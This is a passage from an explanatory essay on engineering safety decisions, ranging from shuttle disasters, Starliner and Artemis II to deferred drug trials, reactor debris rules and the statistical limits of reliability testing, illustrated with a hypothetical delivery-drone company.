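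The shuttle's requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, so falling foam was a known violation. NASA flew anyway because of an unverified belief that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how this belief took hold. After the first shuttle flight in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing that flight if they had known how much debris to expect. But shuttles kept returning safely with damaged tiles, and NASA came to see the damage as a maintenance job.

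NASA's records reflected the change. The foam that hit Columbia came from the "bipod ramp", a wedge shaped by hand near the struts that joined the shuttle to its tank. A ramp first lost a large piece in 1983, and NASA closed the problem after repairing the tiles, without documenting any correction to the foam. After another loss in 1992, one office closed its report by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and another decided that foam loss was not a safety issue. NASA later closed some foam reports because the debris was "in family", its term for a problem it had already met and understood. But the board found that NASA still did not fully understand why the foam came off.

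An earlier flight had come close to disaster in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later said that hot gas might otherwise have burned through.

In October 2002, Atlantis lost another large piece of ramp foam, which struck one of the boosters. Photographic analysts recommended recording an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next flight. A board led by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause. The action was due after the next launch, and the deadline later slipped to after Columbia's planned return. NASA's rules did not require managers to discuss an open action at a readiness review, and Columbia's review documents do not mention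 the October foam loss.

At the review for the mission before Columbia's, managers had approved the reasons for flying. The manager of the tank project argued that the ramp's design had not changed, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that foam had not dangerously damaged a shuttle in 112 flights. The design had in fact changed. NASA's safety office added an estimate that the ramps had a 99% chance of keeping their foam, but the calculation left out three earlier losses and included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed any. After the accident, the board found that the left-hand ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%.

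Participants questioned the label "not a safety-of-flight issue" and replaced it with "accepted risk", but they did not change the tank. They had a reason to hurry, because a delay would have threatened the schedule for building the space station.

Once Columbia was in orbit, engineers worried about the foam strike, but managers declined to ask for pictures of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that programme leaders had decided long before any analysis began that the strike was a maintenance matter. They had also assumed, without study, that nobody could do anything about serious damage.

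Waivers had become routine as well. The board counted 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. The board contrasted this with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which grants few waivers and does not let programme managers adapt safety requirements on their own authority.

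### Normalised deviance

After Challenger, many social scientists blamed "groupthink", in which members of a close group suppress their doubts. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* describes this as the dominant theory until 1996, when the sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan's explanation was the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat an unexpected result as normal.

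The designers of the O-rings, for example, expected no erosion. When some appeared, engineers worked out how much a ring could tolerate, and after that a damaged ring within the limit counted as an expected result. Each decision went only slightly further than the last, so nobody had to decide all at once to accept hot gas burning through a seal. Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which the layers of a large organisation keep information from the people who need it. On this account, managers followed their usual procedures and believed that the evidence supported their decisions, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

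The best-known objection is that this account understates the role of power. Charles Perrow, also a sociologist of accidents, argued that managers had overruled engineers who saw the danger, and that calling this "culture" obscures who made the decision. What happened the night before Challenger's final launch supports Perrow to some extent, because Boisjoly and Thompson did not regard a cold launch as normal and lost the argument to people with more authority. Vaughan's account better explains why they had so little evidence to present. Engineers had spent years calculating how much damage was tolerable, and much less time finding out how the joint behaved in the cold.

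Vaughan's emphasis on people following the rules also fits the evidence imperfectly, since Marshall broke NASA's rule on reporting launch constraints.

The Columbia board adopted Vaughan's theory and found the same pattern in the history of the foam. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, notes that Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the board's report, so this is weaker confirmation than it seems. The theory is also easier to apply after an accident. People in every long-running programme come to accept some anomalies. Many of these are harmless, but a review board cannot identify which ones from Vaughan's account alone.

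### Starliner's leaks and thrusters

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first crewed flight in June 2024, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Before the launch, engineers had found a small leak of helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters. They suspected a faulty seal. Replacing it would have meant taking the capsule off its rocket, and NASA and Boeing managers decided to fly with the leak after calculating that Starliner could tolerate a much worse one. Some thrusters had also shut down on an uncrewed flight in 2022.

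More helium leaks appeared in orbit, and five thrusters shut down as Starliner approached the station. The crew docked after controllers recovered four of the thrusters. Engineers then spent the summer firing a similar thruster on the ground. They found that heat could make a seal swell and restrict propellant flow, but they could not confidently predict how the thrusters would behave during the return flight.

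Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring the astronauts back safely. NASA decided in August to return it empty, and it landed without serious trouble in September. Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after about nine months on a mission planned to last about eight days.

The managers' calculation about the helium leak was correct, since the capsule never ran short of gas. Their mistake was to put a crew aboard before anyone properly understood the thrusters. In its investigation report, published in February 2026, NASA blamed gaps in testing and poor leadership as well as the hardware. NASA classified the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category, according to Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). The agency had previously been reluctant to criticise itself or Boeing.

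### Artemis II's heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew in 2022, on the Artemis I mission. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away gradually during re-entry. After the capsule returned, NASA found more than 100 places where charred material had cracked and broken off. Instruments showed that a crew would have been safe. But the shield has no backup, and the next mission, Artemis II, would carry four astronauts.

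After more than 100 tests, NASA (2024) announced that trapped gas had cracked Orion's heat shield and blown pieces off. Orion had used a "skip" re-entry, dipping into the atmosphere, rising again and then making its final descent. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* explains that strong heating makes the shield's charred layer porous enough for gas to escape. As the capsule rose, the heating eased and this layer became less porous, but the hot material underneath kept producing gas, so pressure built up.

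The most useful clue was that a few patches of the shield's Avcoat were more porous than the rest and did not crack, as a NASA official explained in The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024). NASA also reproduced the damage on the ground, and an independent review team agreed with NASA's explanation.

NASA could therefore change either the shield's material or the reentry conditions. The shield for Artemis II was already attached to its capsule, and replacing it would have delayed the mission by at least 18 months. NASA kept the shield and shortened the skip, so that heating would keep the charred layer porous. The shorter skip reduced the distance Orion could travel after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 to 1,775 nautical miles, which left less room to avoid bad weather. It also removed about half of each launch window.

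The decision still carried an obvious risk, because the damage could have been worse than before if the explanation was wrong or the new path did not work as planned. Krishna (2026) reports in *Artemis II's last test* that the new shield was even less porous than the old one. NASA had chosen the denser material because it made the bonds between shield and capsule easier to test.

NASA therefore also examined what would happen if an entire block of Avcoat came off. Its analysis showed that heat would reach deeper into the capsule, but that the carbon-fibre structure behind the shield would hold and the crew would survive.

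Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, reviewed the work in January 2026 and objected publicly. He argued that NASA did not really understand the cause because it had no validated model that combined all the physics. He also criticised the agency for putting a crew on the new path before testing it on an uncrewed flight, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*.

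Danny Olivas, another former astronaut who reviewed the evidence, agreed that NASA did not fully understand the physics, since no laboratory can fully recreate a return from the Moon. But he considered the risk acceptable, mainly because of the analysis of a missing block. NASA had let him see whatever he wanted and had run independent tests at his request.

Camarda and Olivas agreed about much of the evidence but differed on whether NASA needed to know exactly why the shield had cracked, or only that the crew would survive if it cracked again. Olivas's position is reasonable if the analysis of the missing block is sound, but that analysis was a prediction that no flight had tested. An uncrewed flight would have tested the new path directly. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, kept to the plan, and the crew, who had followed the investigation and attended its meetings, supported him.

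Artemis II landed safely on 10 April 2026. Members of NASA's independent safety panel later reviewed the heat shield's condition. Ars Technica reported that they heard of about nine places where charred material had broken off, compared with more than 100 on Artemis I. NASA still plans to use more porous Avcoat on later missions, which should allow Orion to make longer skips again.

### Tested explanations and familiar anomalies

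In all four cases, managers could give reasons for flying. The table compares those reasons as they stood before launch.

| Flight | Explanation of the anomaly | What NASA changed | Protection if the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Hot gas reached the rings through holes in the putty, and a weak leak check had missed a bad ring | Leak-check pressure, which made holes more likely | A second ring that NASA had already classed as unreliable |
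| Columbia | None that NASA had confirmed; earlier flights had survived | Nothing | None planned |
| Starliner (helium leak) | A faulty seal | Nothing | Spare helium, and the space station as a refuge |
| Artemis II | Trapped gas, reproduced in ground tests | The re-entry path | Analysis showing that the structure behind the shield would hold |

A tested explanation makes predictions that could be wrong. If trapped gas had cracked the Artemis I heat shield, the more porous patches should have been damaged less, and they were. The explanation also suggested a change that should reduce the damage. But the statement that foam had never seriously harmed a shuttle did not explain why foam would fall in smaller pieces or miss the wing on the next flight.

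Challenger's managers had calculations and tests, so numbers alone do not make an explanation sound. The difference lies in how managers respond when a prediction fails. Thiokol had calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, but the ring from April 1985 had lost nearly twice as much. Mulloy answered that the limit applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one had not. That was true, but it meant the calculation did not cover the most dangerous case. At the next top-level readiness review, nobody pointed out that the damage had exceeded the prediction.

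An explanation also holds only for the conditions in which engineers have tested it. Challenger's joints were 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight simply because of the weather on the scheduled launch day. Artemis II's new path also took it outside familiar conditions, and Camarda was right to press the point, but NASA had chosen that path because its tests showed that it would reduce the damage.

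A backup matters most when the explanation for a problem is uncertain. Starliner's crew could wait at the station while engineers investigated, so NASA did not have to follow a poor decision to launch with another poor decision. Artemis II's crew had no such refuge and depended on the analysis of the missing block.

These differences are easier to see now that the outcomes are known. The four flights are also famous cases, so they cannot show how often NASA has flown with similar questions open and had no trouble.

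### What a safe return shows

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the shuttle decisions to Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger is very little evidence that it was wise to play.

The same is true of Artemis II. Before the flight, Ed Pope, a materials expert quoted by Scientific American, put the risk of a heat shield failure between one in five and one in 50. Suppose an observer thought these two figures equally likely to be right. The chance of a safe return would be 80% if the risk was one in five and 98% if it was one in 50. After the safe return, the probability that the risk had been one in five falls only from 50% to 45% (80 ÷ 178). The crew's survival therefore gives an observer who thought the flight reckless almost no reason to change that opinion.

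A longer record helps only if it consists of relevant trials. At 95% confidence, 112 flights without dangerous foam damage would show that the risk was below about 1 in 38 per flight. But most of those flights were not known to have lost foam from the bipod ramp, and the same slides listed only three that had. At the same confidence, three harmless losses show only that such a loss causes disaster less than 63% of the time.

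The condition of a returned spacecraft can be far more informative than its survival. Before Artemis II landed, the Orion programme manager predicted that some charred material would come off, but much less than on Artemis I. Artemis II had nine damaged places, compared with more than 100 on Artemis I, which is good evidence that NASA had understood the problem and chosen an effective remedy. This result provides little support for the analysis of a missing block, because the reported damage was far milder than the loss of a block.

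Starliner's safe landing without a crew was similarly weak evidence that NASA had been too cautious. NASA had said only that the risk was too uncertain to put two people aboard, not that the capsule would probably fail.

The drone company could easily make the same mistake with R1, its parachute requirement. A thousand deliveries without an injury don't show whether the parachute opens in time if no drone has lost power. If a drone loses power and the parachute opens late, it might still land without hurting anyone. Counting only injuries would make that flight look like a success. The company therefore needs to record the parachute's opening time and stop flights over people whenever it exceeds the limit.

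## Closing gaps after release

Suppose the drone company's parachute opens on time in 300 tests in a row, as the board required before any flight over people. All 300 parachutes were new, so nobody knows how well one will open after a year folded inside a drone, through summer heat and winter damp. An oven and a damp chamber could imitate some of that wear in weeks, but engineers would have to show that the imitation was accurate. The company may learn more by keeping some drones in service for a year and finishing this part of R1 afterward.

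### The terms of a conditional release

A conditional release lets people use a system while engineers finish verifying it. For the ageing parachutes, the terms might look like this.

| Term | What the company agrees to |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of flight test, who has a budget for the work |
| Deadline | Results for year-old parachutes within 14 months of the first delivery |
| Limited exposure | No more than 50 drones in service until the results arrive |
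| Monitoring | Open five used parachutes over empty land after three, six and nine months, and 20 after a year, and record the opening times |
| Trigger for withdrawal | If one opens late, ground every drone whose parachute is older than the last batch that passed |
| Review | Compare the results with the prediction, set a replacement age, and look for other parts that engineers tested only when new |

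The cap on fleet size limits the harm if the answer is bad or late. In the earlier invented example, a drone without a working parachute has a 1 in 500 chance of killing someone during its life. If that life is three years and year-old parachutes turn out to be useless, each further year in service would cause about 0.03 expected deaths in a fleet of 50, but 0.67 in a fleet of 1,000. The cap also gives the company a reason to finish the work, because it cannot expand the fleet until the work is done.

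Monitoring has to be able to detect the failure in question. If a parachute must open within two seconds, measured opening times can show when it fails to, unlike injury counts. Recording the times is also more useful than recording only pass or fail, because if the average rises from 1.5 to 1.8 seconds, the company has a warning before any parachute fails.

The company should settle the trigger before release, when nobody has a reason to explain away a late parachute. It should also decide what happens if the deadline passes with no result. If permission to fly continues until somebody proves a danger, a missing test favours flying, as it did the night before Challenger's last launch. Letting permission expire instead would require the company to produce evidence to keep flying.

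### Drugs approved before the final trial

The most thorough counts of how often deferred work gets done come from medicine. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale, to test whether patients benefit. The trial mainly addresses benefit rather than safety, so the comparison with engineering is more relevant to whether deferred work gets done than to how dangerous the gap is.

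HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers the 278 applications that FDA's drug centre granted accelerated approval from 1992 to the end of 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104 (34%), at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and four applications had trials five to nearly 12 years late. Companies or FDA had withdrawn 13% of all the approvals, half of them since January 2021. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs with overdue trials, before those drugs' benefit had been confirmed.

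The 34% figure makes punctuality look better than it was, because it leaves out trials that finished late and the 104 include many that were not yet due. Anjali Deshmukh, a law professor, and colleagues also counted late finishes, for drugs approved between January 2012 and July 2021. Eglovitch (2023) reported in *Study* that they found more than half of the confirmatory studies missed their due date and manufacturers faced few consequences. According to HCPLive, the group examined 177 trial requirements, and the median time from approval to completion was 3.5 years. Companies therefore seem to finish most of the deferred work, but often late.

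Some delays had understandable causes, and BioPharma Dive named changes in the standard of care and in the drug's ownership among the main ones. If doctors adopt a better treatment halfway through a trial, comparing the new drug with the old treatment may no longer be useful or ethical. Changes of ownership are more familiar in engineering, where a commitment can also be forgotten when the person who made it leaves.

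A trial is also harder to start once the drug is on sale, because patients who can get it from their doctor have less reason to join a study that might give them something else. CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say* describes how senior FDA cancer officials argued in September 2022 against waiting until after approval to begin the confirmatory trial.

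That December, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The act also requires companies to report progress about every six months and gives FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. In draft guidance in January 2025, FDA proposed to treat a trial as under way if the company had begun enrolling patients, had set a realistic completion date and was likely to meet it. FDA can therefore test the plan before release, while the company still needs its approval.

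Both counts of late trials end before the law took effect, so they cannot show whether it works. In a January 2025 report quoted by Pharmacy Times (2025), the inspector general's office was still critical, calling the confirmatory trial FDA's "primary guardrail" and saying its execution had been limited. The office recommended clearer guidelines on when FDA staff should consult the agency's council on accelerated approval, and better records of meetings with companies. FDA agreed only to improve the records.

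### Debris in reactor cooling systems

Generic Safety Issue 191 concerns what would happen if a large pipe broke in a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States. A jet of steam and water from the break would tear insulation off nearby pipes. Emergency pumps would first cool the core with water from a tank, then recirculate the water that had collected at the bottom of the containment building. Debris in that water could damage the core by clogging the strainers that protect the pumps, or by passing through them and clogging the spaces around the fuel.

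The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has pursued this question in various forms for more than 40 years. The main dates come from the NRC's *Issue 191* and its correspondence with individual plants.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1979 | The NRC declares blockage an unresolved safety issue |
| 1985 | NRC staff present their resolution |
| 1996 | After research on another reactor type reveals new ways to clog a strainer, the NRC opens Issue 191 |
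| 2001 | Calculations show that blockage is a credible danger |
| 2003 | The NRC asks plants to confirm that they comply with the rules or describe their interim measures |
| 2004 | The NRC asks plants to evaluate their systems and make any changes needed, by the end of 2007 |
| 2012 | The commission approves three ways for plants to settle the matter |
| 2019 | The NRC closes the general issue, but some plants still owe final answers |
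| 2023 | The NRC accepts the final answer from the Surry plant in Virginia |

In September 1996, the NRC considered the issue "nearly-resolved" because an action plan existed. It later gave the issue a high priority, and closing it took another 23 years.

Entergy, which operated the Palisades plant in Michigan, described its interim measures in *Request for Extension of Completion Date for Corrective Actions* (2007). They included training staff to recognise a clogged strainer and preparing another source of water. Staff would also respond to smaller leaks, beginning the leak procedure at 0.15 gallons a minute instead of one and shutting the reactor down at 10 instead of 20. During a refuelling shutdown that autumn, Entergy had replaced about 52 square feet of screens with about 3,500 square feet of strainers.

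Entergy still had not shown that the new strainers would work if chemical deposits formed after an accident. It asked for six more months, partly because the strainer supplier had delayed tests for all its customers. The NRC's conditions for such extensions resembled the terms of a good conditional release. A plant needed a dated plan with some margin, and interim measures in place before the original deadline. A plant that wanted more than a few months was more likely to get an extension if it also made temporary physical improvements.

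Plants across the industry improved their hardware much faster than they proved it was adequate. All of them greatly enlarged their screens, but engineers can't test the screens by putting torn insulation into a working reactor's cooling system. As NRC's *PWR Sump Performance* explains, they had to test models elsewhere and then show that the models behaved enough like the plant. Engineers also had more to investigate after tests in 2005 revealed that chemicals in the water could form deposits and make a layer of fibres much harder to pump water through. They then had to study debris that reached the fuel. In 2010, the NRC rejected tests that some plants had used to argue that a broken pipe would produce less debris, so the industry ran new ones. Even among plants with little fibrous insulation, the earliest final closure on the NRC's list came in December 2013, six years after the deadline.

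The NRC let the plants run throughout because it judged that a large pipe break was very unlikely and that the new strainers and interim measures had already reduced the danger. That was probably sensible, since shutting down dozens of reactors would also have caused serious problems. But no accident has tested the NRC's reasoning. The original deadline was also based on the assumption that engineers knew how much work remained.

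### A commitment that disappeared

In February 2017, the NRC closed the 2004 request for Palisades because Entergy planned to shut the plant in October 2018. Entergy then postponed the shutdown until 2022 and submitted a new schedule for the unfinished work. In March 2019, it cancelled its three remaining commitments because the plant was going to close, but the reactor ran for another three years.

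Holtec bought Palisades to dismantle it but later decided to restart it. In *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2024), a letter to the NRC, Holtec reinstated the three commitments and planned to send its final response by mid-2026. If the analysis showed that insulation needed replacing, though, Holtec could wait to replace it until the first refuelling shutdown after the NRC approved its approach.

Alan Blind, a member of the public, petitioned the NRC about this schedule in September 2025. The NRC decided that immediate action was not warranted (Rivera-Varona, 2026, *Quarterly Status Report of Public Petitions*). In August 2026, Galvin told Blind that a review board was still considering whether to accept the petition (Galvin, 2026, *Fourth Status Update on the NRC Staff Evaluation*).

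Debris at Palisades is probably much less dangerous than it was before 2007, because the strainers are larger. The commitments were weak because they were tied to a planned closing date, which Entergy could move. A condition tied to operation, such as "no power after October 2018 without a final response", would still have applied after both the postponement and the sale.

### Why leverage falls after release

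Before release, a company needs permission and can get it only by producing evidence. After release, it already has permission, so anyone who insists on the missing test has to threaten to revoke that permission.

After release, other people depend on the product. AJMC (2025) quotes a critic of accelerated approval on the "huge disruption" of taking patients off a drug they already use. Some of those patients may believe, perhaps correctly, that the drug is keeping them alive. Dependence can begin before a system starts operating. Palisades has a contract to supply two rural power cooperatives, with a March 2027 deadline for generating electricity, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026). The drone company would face similar pressure once a pharmacy had replaced its van service with drones.

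Time also seems to strengthen the case for leaving things alone. Twenty years without a large pipe break provide no evidence about whether a reactor's strainers work, but anyone proposing an expensive shutdown will have to explain why the 21st year is different. Industry representatives told the commission in 2010 that plants' improvements had already resolved the safety implications of Issue 191. They proposed closing it by taking credit for the high chance that operators would notice a leak before a pipe broke. The NRC staff, who had never allowed that credit for this purpose, refused. The argument had some merit, but accepting it would have meant closing the issue without proof that the strainers worked, on the grounds that they were unlikely to be needed.

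A regulator or customer can keep some leverage by withholding something the developer wants. Insurers could pay less for a drug until its trial succeeds, and the drone company's board can refuse to let the fleet grow. Letting an approval expire puts more pressure on the developer but can hurt users who did nothing wrong. If a drug's trial is overdue, stopping new prescriptions while existing patients continue treatment would often be fairer than suddenly withdrawing the drug.

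### What only service can teach

Some evidence comes only from use. For example, the vibrating pipes at Vogtle Unit 3 were discovered only during start-up tests. Service also shows how parts age and how users behave in ways nobody expected.

The steam generators at Palisades are a current example. They contain thousands of thin tubes that separate the reactor's cooling water from the water that becomes steam. While the plant was shut, its owners did not control the water chemistry properly, and inspectors later found that 1,032 of the 16,438 tubes had degraded. Workers repaired tubes with metal sleeves, a method that another plant had used successfully for more than ten years, but it remained uncertain how fast new cracks would grow. The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said in their *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations*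 (2025) that the date of the next inspection must allow for this uncertainty. They also urged inspectors to be especially vigilant during the first operating cycle and to scrutinise any rise in leakage between the two water systems, because leakage can reveal a cracked tube before it breaks.

A staged release adds people, places or power in steps, with a decision before each one. Holtec, for example, planned to take several weeks to raise the Palisades nuclear reactor from low power to full power, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). The reactor had not restarted by late October 2026. Staging is a better test than more laboratory work when real conditions are hard to imitate, early failures do little harm, and failures would show up soon enough to affect the next step.

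Timing matters most for faults that develop slowly. Suppose the drone company puts 50 drones into service six months before the other 950, and parachutes become unreliable after a year. The first group will show the problem when the other parachutes are six months old, which leaves six months to replace them. If all 1,000 drones start together, they all reach the dangerous age at once. The first group also has to operate in the same conditions as the rest, since 50 drones in a dry inland suburb would reveal little about parachutes on a damp coast.

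Staging does not help with a failure that only a rare event would expose. Raising the power slowly at Palisades could reveal a leaking tube or a vibrating pipe, but it would not show whether debris would clog the strainers after a pipe break. Similarly, a small first fleet would make far too few landings to verify R3.

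## Requirements that no available test can verify

The drone company cannot make enough landings before release to prove R3, which allows an injury in fewer than one landing in a million. A short calculation, which works for any rare failure, estimates the shortfall in landings.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a fraction p of landings injure someone, and each landing is independent of the others. The chance of n landings in a row without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest injury rate that is still plausible after n clean landings, engineers set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

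(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be less than 5%. Engineers call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. This is why the company needs about 300 successful parachute openings in a row to support a claim that 99 in 100 will open.

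| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free landings needed | Time at 200 landings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in a million (R3) | 3 million | 41 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 41,000 years |

After a single injury, verifying R3 would take about 4.7 million landings, or 65 years. A drone that barely met R3 would probably fail the test, because it would have a 5% chance of making 3 million landings without hurting anyone. Even a drone ten times safer than R3 requires would fail about a quarter of the time.

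### When past landings stop counting

The bound applies only to the system that made the landings. If the company updates its landing software every month, each version makes about 6,000 test landings. With no injuries, the upper bound for that version is 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the rate that R3 allows. Earlier landings may still count if an update changed only the parcel-tracking screen, but engineers have to check this by analyzing the design.

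The trials must also resemble real use. A drone that lands in an empty field cannot injure anyone, so 3 million landings there would provide no evidence about R3. Landings in real gardens would be better evidence, but not if they all took place in dry weather while children were at school. A simulator could run 3 million landings in days, but the bound would apply only to a simulated drone among simulated people. The company would still have to show that real people behave the same way.

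### The limits of reliability testing

Aircraft software often has to meet far stricter targets than R3. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a failure would still be 114 years.

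Some engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolation. As programmers find and fix faults, the failure rate falls, and engineers can fit a curve to the earlier rates to predict the next one. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. On the fitted curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The calculation also assumed that the curve kept its shape far beyond the data.

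If a system receives one input a day in service but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 months. This exception could help with a system that acts only occasionally, but not with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If an observer has no useful opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the observer should give it only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. In a separate paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

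### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know more than that observer, including how the drone works, how similar drones have performed and what their own analyses found. In later Bayesian work, how much this knowledge can add to a test depends heavily on what the engineers believe might be wrong.

Suppose the company's engineers are 90% sure, before any test landings, that the injury rate is one in a million. They then make 30,000 landings without an injury. The table shows their new confidence under two assumptions about the remaining 10%.

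| If the drone fails R3, its injury rate is | Chance of 30,000 clean landings at that rate | Confidence in R3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 2 in a million | 94% | 90.3% |

The test is good at ruling out a very dangerous drone but can hardly distinguish one that meets R3 from one that narrowly misses it. In a method called conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then assume the least favourable prior consistent with them. Here, that prior would put the remaining 10% of probability just above one in a million, and the 30,000 landings would add almost nothing to the original 90% confidence.

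So the engineers need evidence for the 90% and a reason to think a faulty drone would fail often enough for the test to detect the fault. The evidence for the 90% must not come from the same landings, or they would count those landings twice. A prior chosen because it produces the desired answer gives that answer no additional support.

### An independent second system

Engineers can also reduce how much they need to prove about any one part. Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk that started up in 1995, has software that shuts down the reactor when instruments detect a fault. Its engineers claimed only that the software would fail roughly once in every 1,000 to 10,000 demands, and for the more frequent kinds of fault they relied on a second protection system that used no software.

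Testing can verify a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with about 30,000 simulated demands. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands.

The assumption that the two systems will fail independently is the weak point, particularly when both use software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, even when they work separately.

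Testing cannot easily settle the matter for reliable systems either. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but these fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers could easily mistake that for proof of independence.

This is a good reason to make the second system very simple and very different from the first. If it is simple enough, engineers may be able to argue that it probably has no design faults. They can then multiply the first system's failure rate by the probability that the second contains any fault, without having to show that the two fail on different demands. However, an assessor who has misjudged one system may have misjudged the other for the same reason.

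### Monitors and restricted use

A runtime monitor applies the same idea to software that is too complicated to verify. The monitor checks a few simple conditions while the system operates and switches to a safe fallback if one is violated. The drone's landing software might use cameras and a trained neural network to choose a clear spot, while a separate monitor could use a heat sensor and make the drone climb if it detects anything warm on the ground.

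Suppose the landing software would hit someone in one landing in 10,000 and the monitor would miss one such case in 100, so that together they would meet R3's limit. The company could support the first figure with 30,000 representative landings, using dummies in place of people, and the second with 300 staged ones. Confidence in the combined result would be at least 90% rather than 95%, because both limits have to hold.

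The monitor can prevent only accidents that its sensor can detect and its fallback can avoid. On a hot day, a warm patio might hide a person from the heat sensor while glare blinds the cameras, so the two failures would not be independent. False alarms could also make the drone climb away so often that it runs out of power over someone else's garden.

Restricting where the drone lands would make the claim even easier to test. If it landed only on fenced pads, people might come within reach during one landing in 100. The landing software could then fail in at most one in 100 of those cases, and the monitor in at most one in 100 of the software's failures. The product is again one in a million, but the company could replace the 30,000 landings with 300 staged ones and watch 300 pads at delivery times to check how often people approached. Combining three limits would lower the confidence, though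 it would still be at least 85%. The calculation would also underestimate the risk if the people who got past the fence were mostly small children, who were hard for both sensors to detect.

### Arguments from process and proxies

Software standards mostly cover how engineers develop a program. In aviation, they require more reviews, tests and independent checks when a failure could have worse effects. These steps remove many faults, but nobody can convert a list of completed reviews into a failure rate. A mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence by showing that the code always does what its specification requires, but it does not cover risks that the specification omits, such as risks to children.

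A programme should still measure reliability where it can. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that this is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every such case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

The company could also replace the requirement with a proxy, a related property that engineers can measure. For example, it could require the drone to touch down at less than one metre per second and to stop descending within half a second of a dummy entering the pad, instead of counting injuries. It could test both in a week.

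The proxy leaves out all injuries with other causes, such as tripping while running to fetch a parcel or getting gravel in the eyes from a rotor. Engineers may also improve the proxy at the expense of the real aim. For example, a slower landing scores better on touchdown speed but keeps the rotors near people for longer. The company should therefore list the proxy as a separate requirement and leave R3 open. Drug regulators face the same problem when they use tumour shrinkage as a proxy.

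### The RAF's Chinook helicopters

The Royal Air Force had two versions of the Chinook helicopter with software that its experts could not verify. It put one into service with restrictions and kept the other in storage for years.

The Chinook Mk2 had a new digital system to control its engines. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Ministry of Defence's aircraft testers declined to support its release in 1993, partly because they could not verify the engine software. They called the risk "unquantifiable". According to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*, a contractor, EDS-Scicon, had abandoned its own assessment after examining less than 20% of the code and finding 485 anomalies. An anomaly need not be dangerous, so the count gives little indication of how often the engines would fail, but it does explain why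 the testers would not vouch for the rest of the code.

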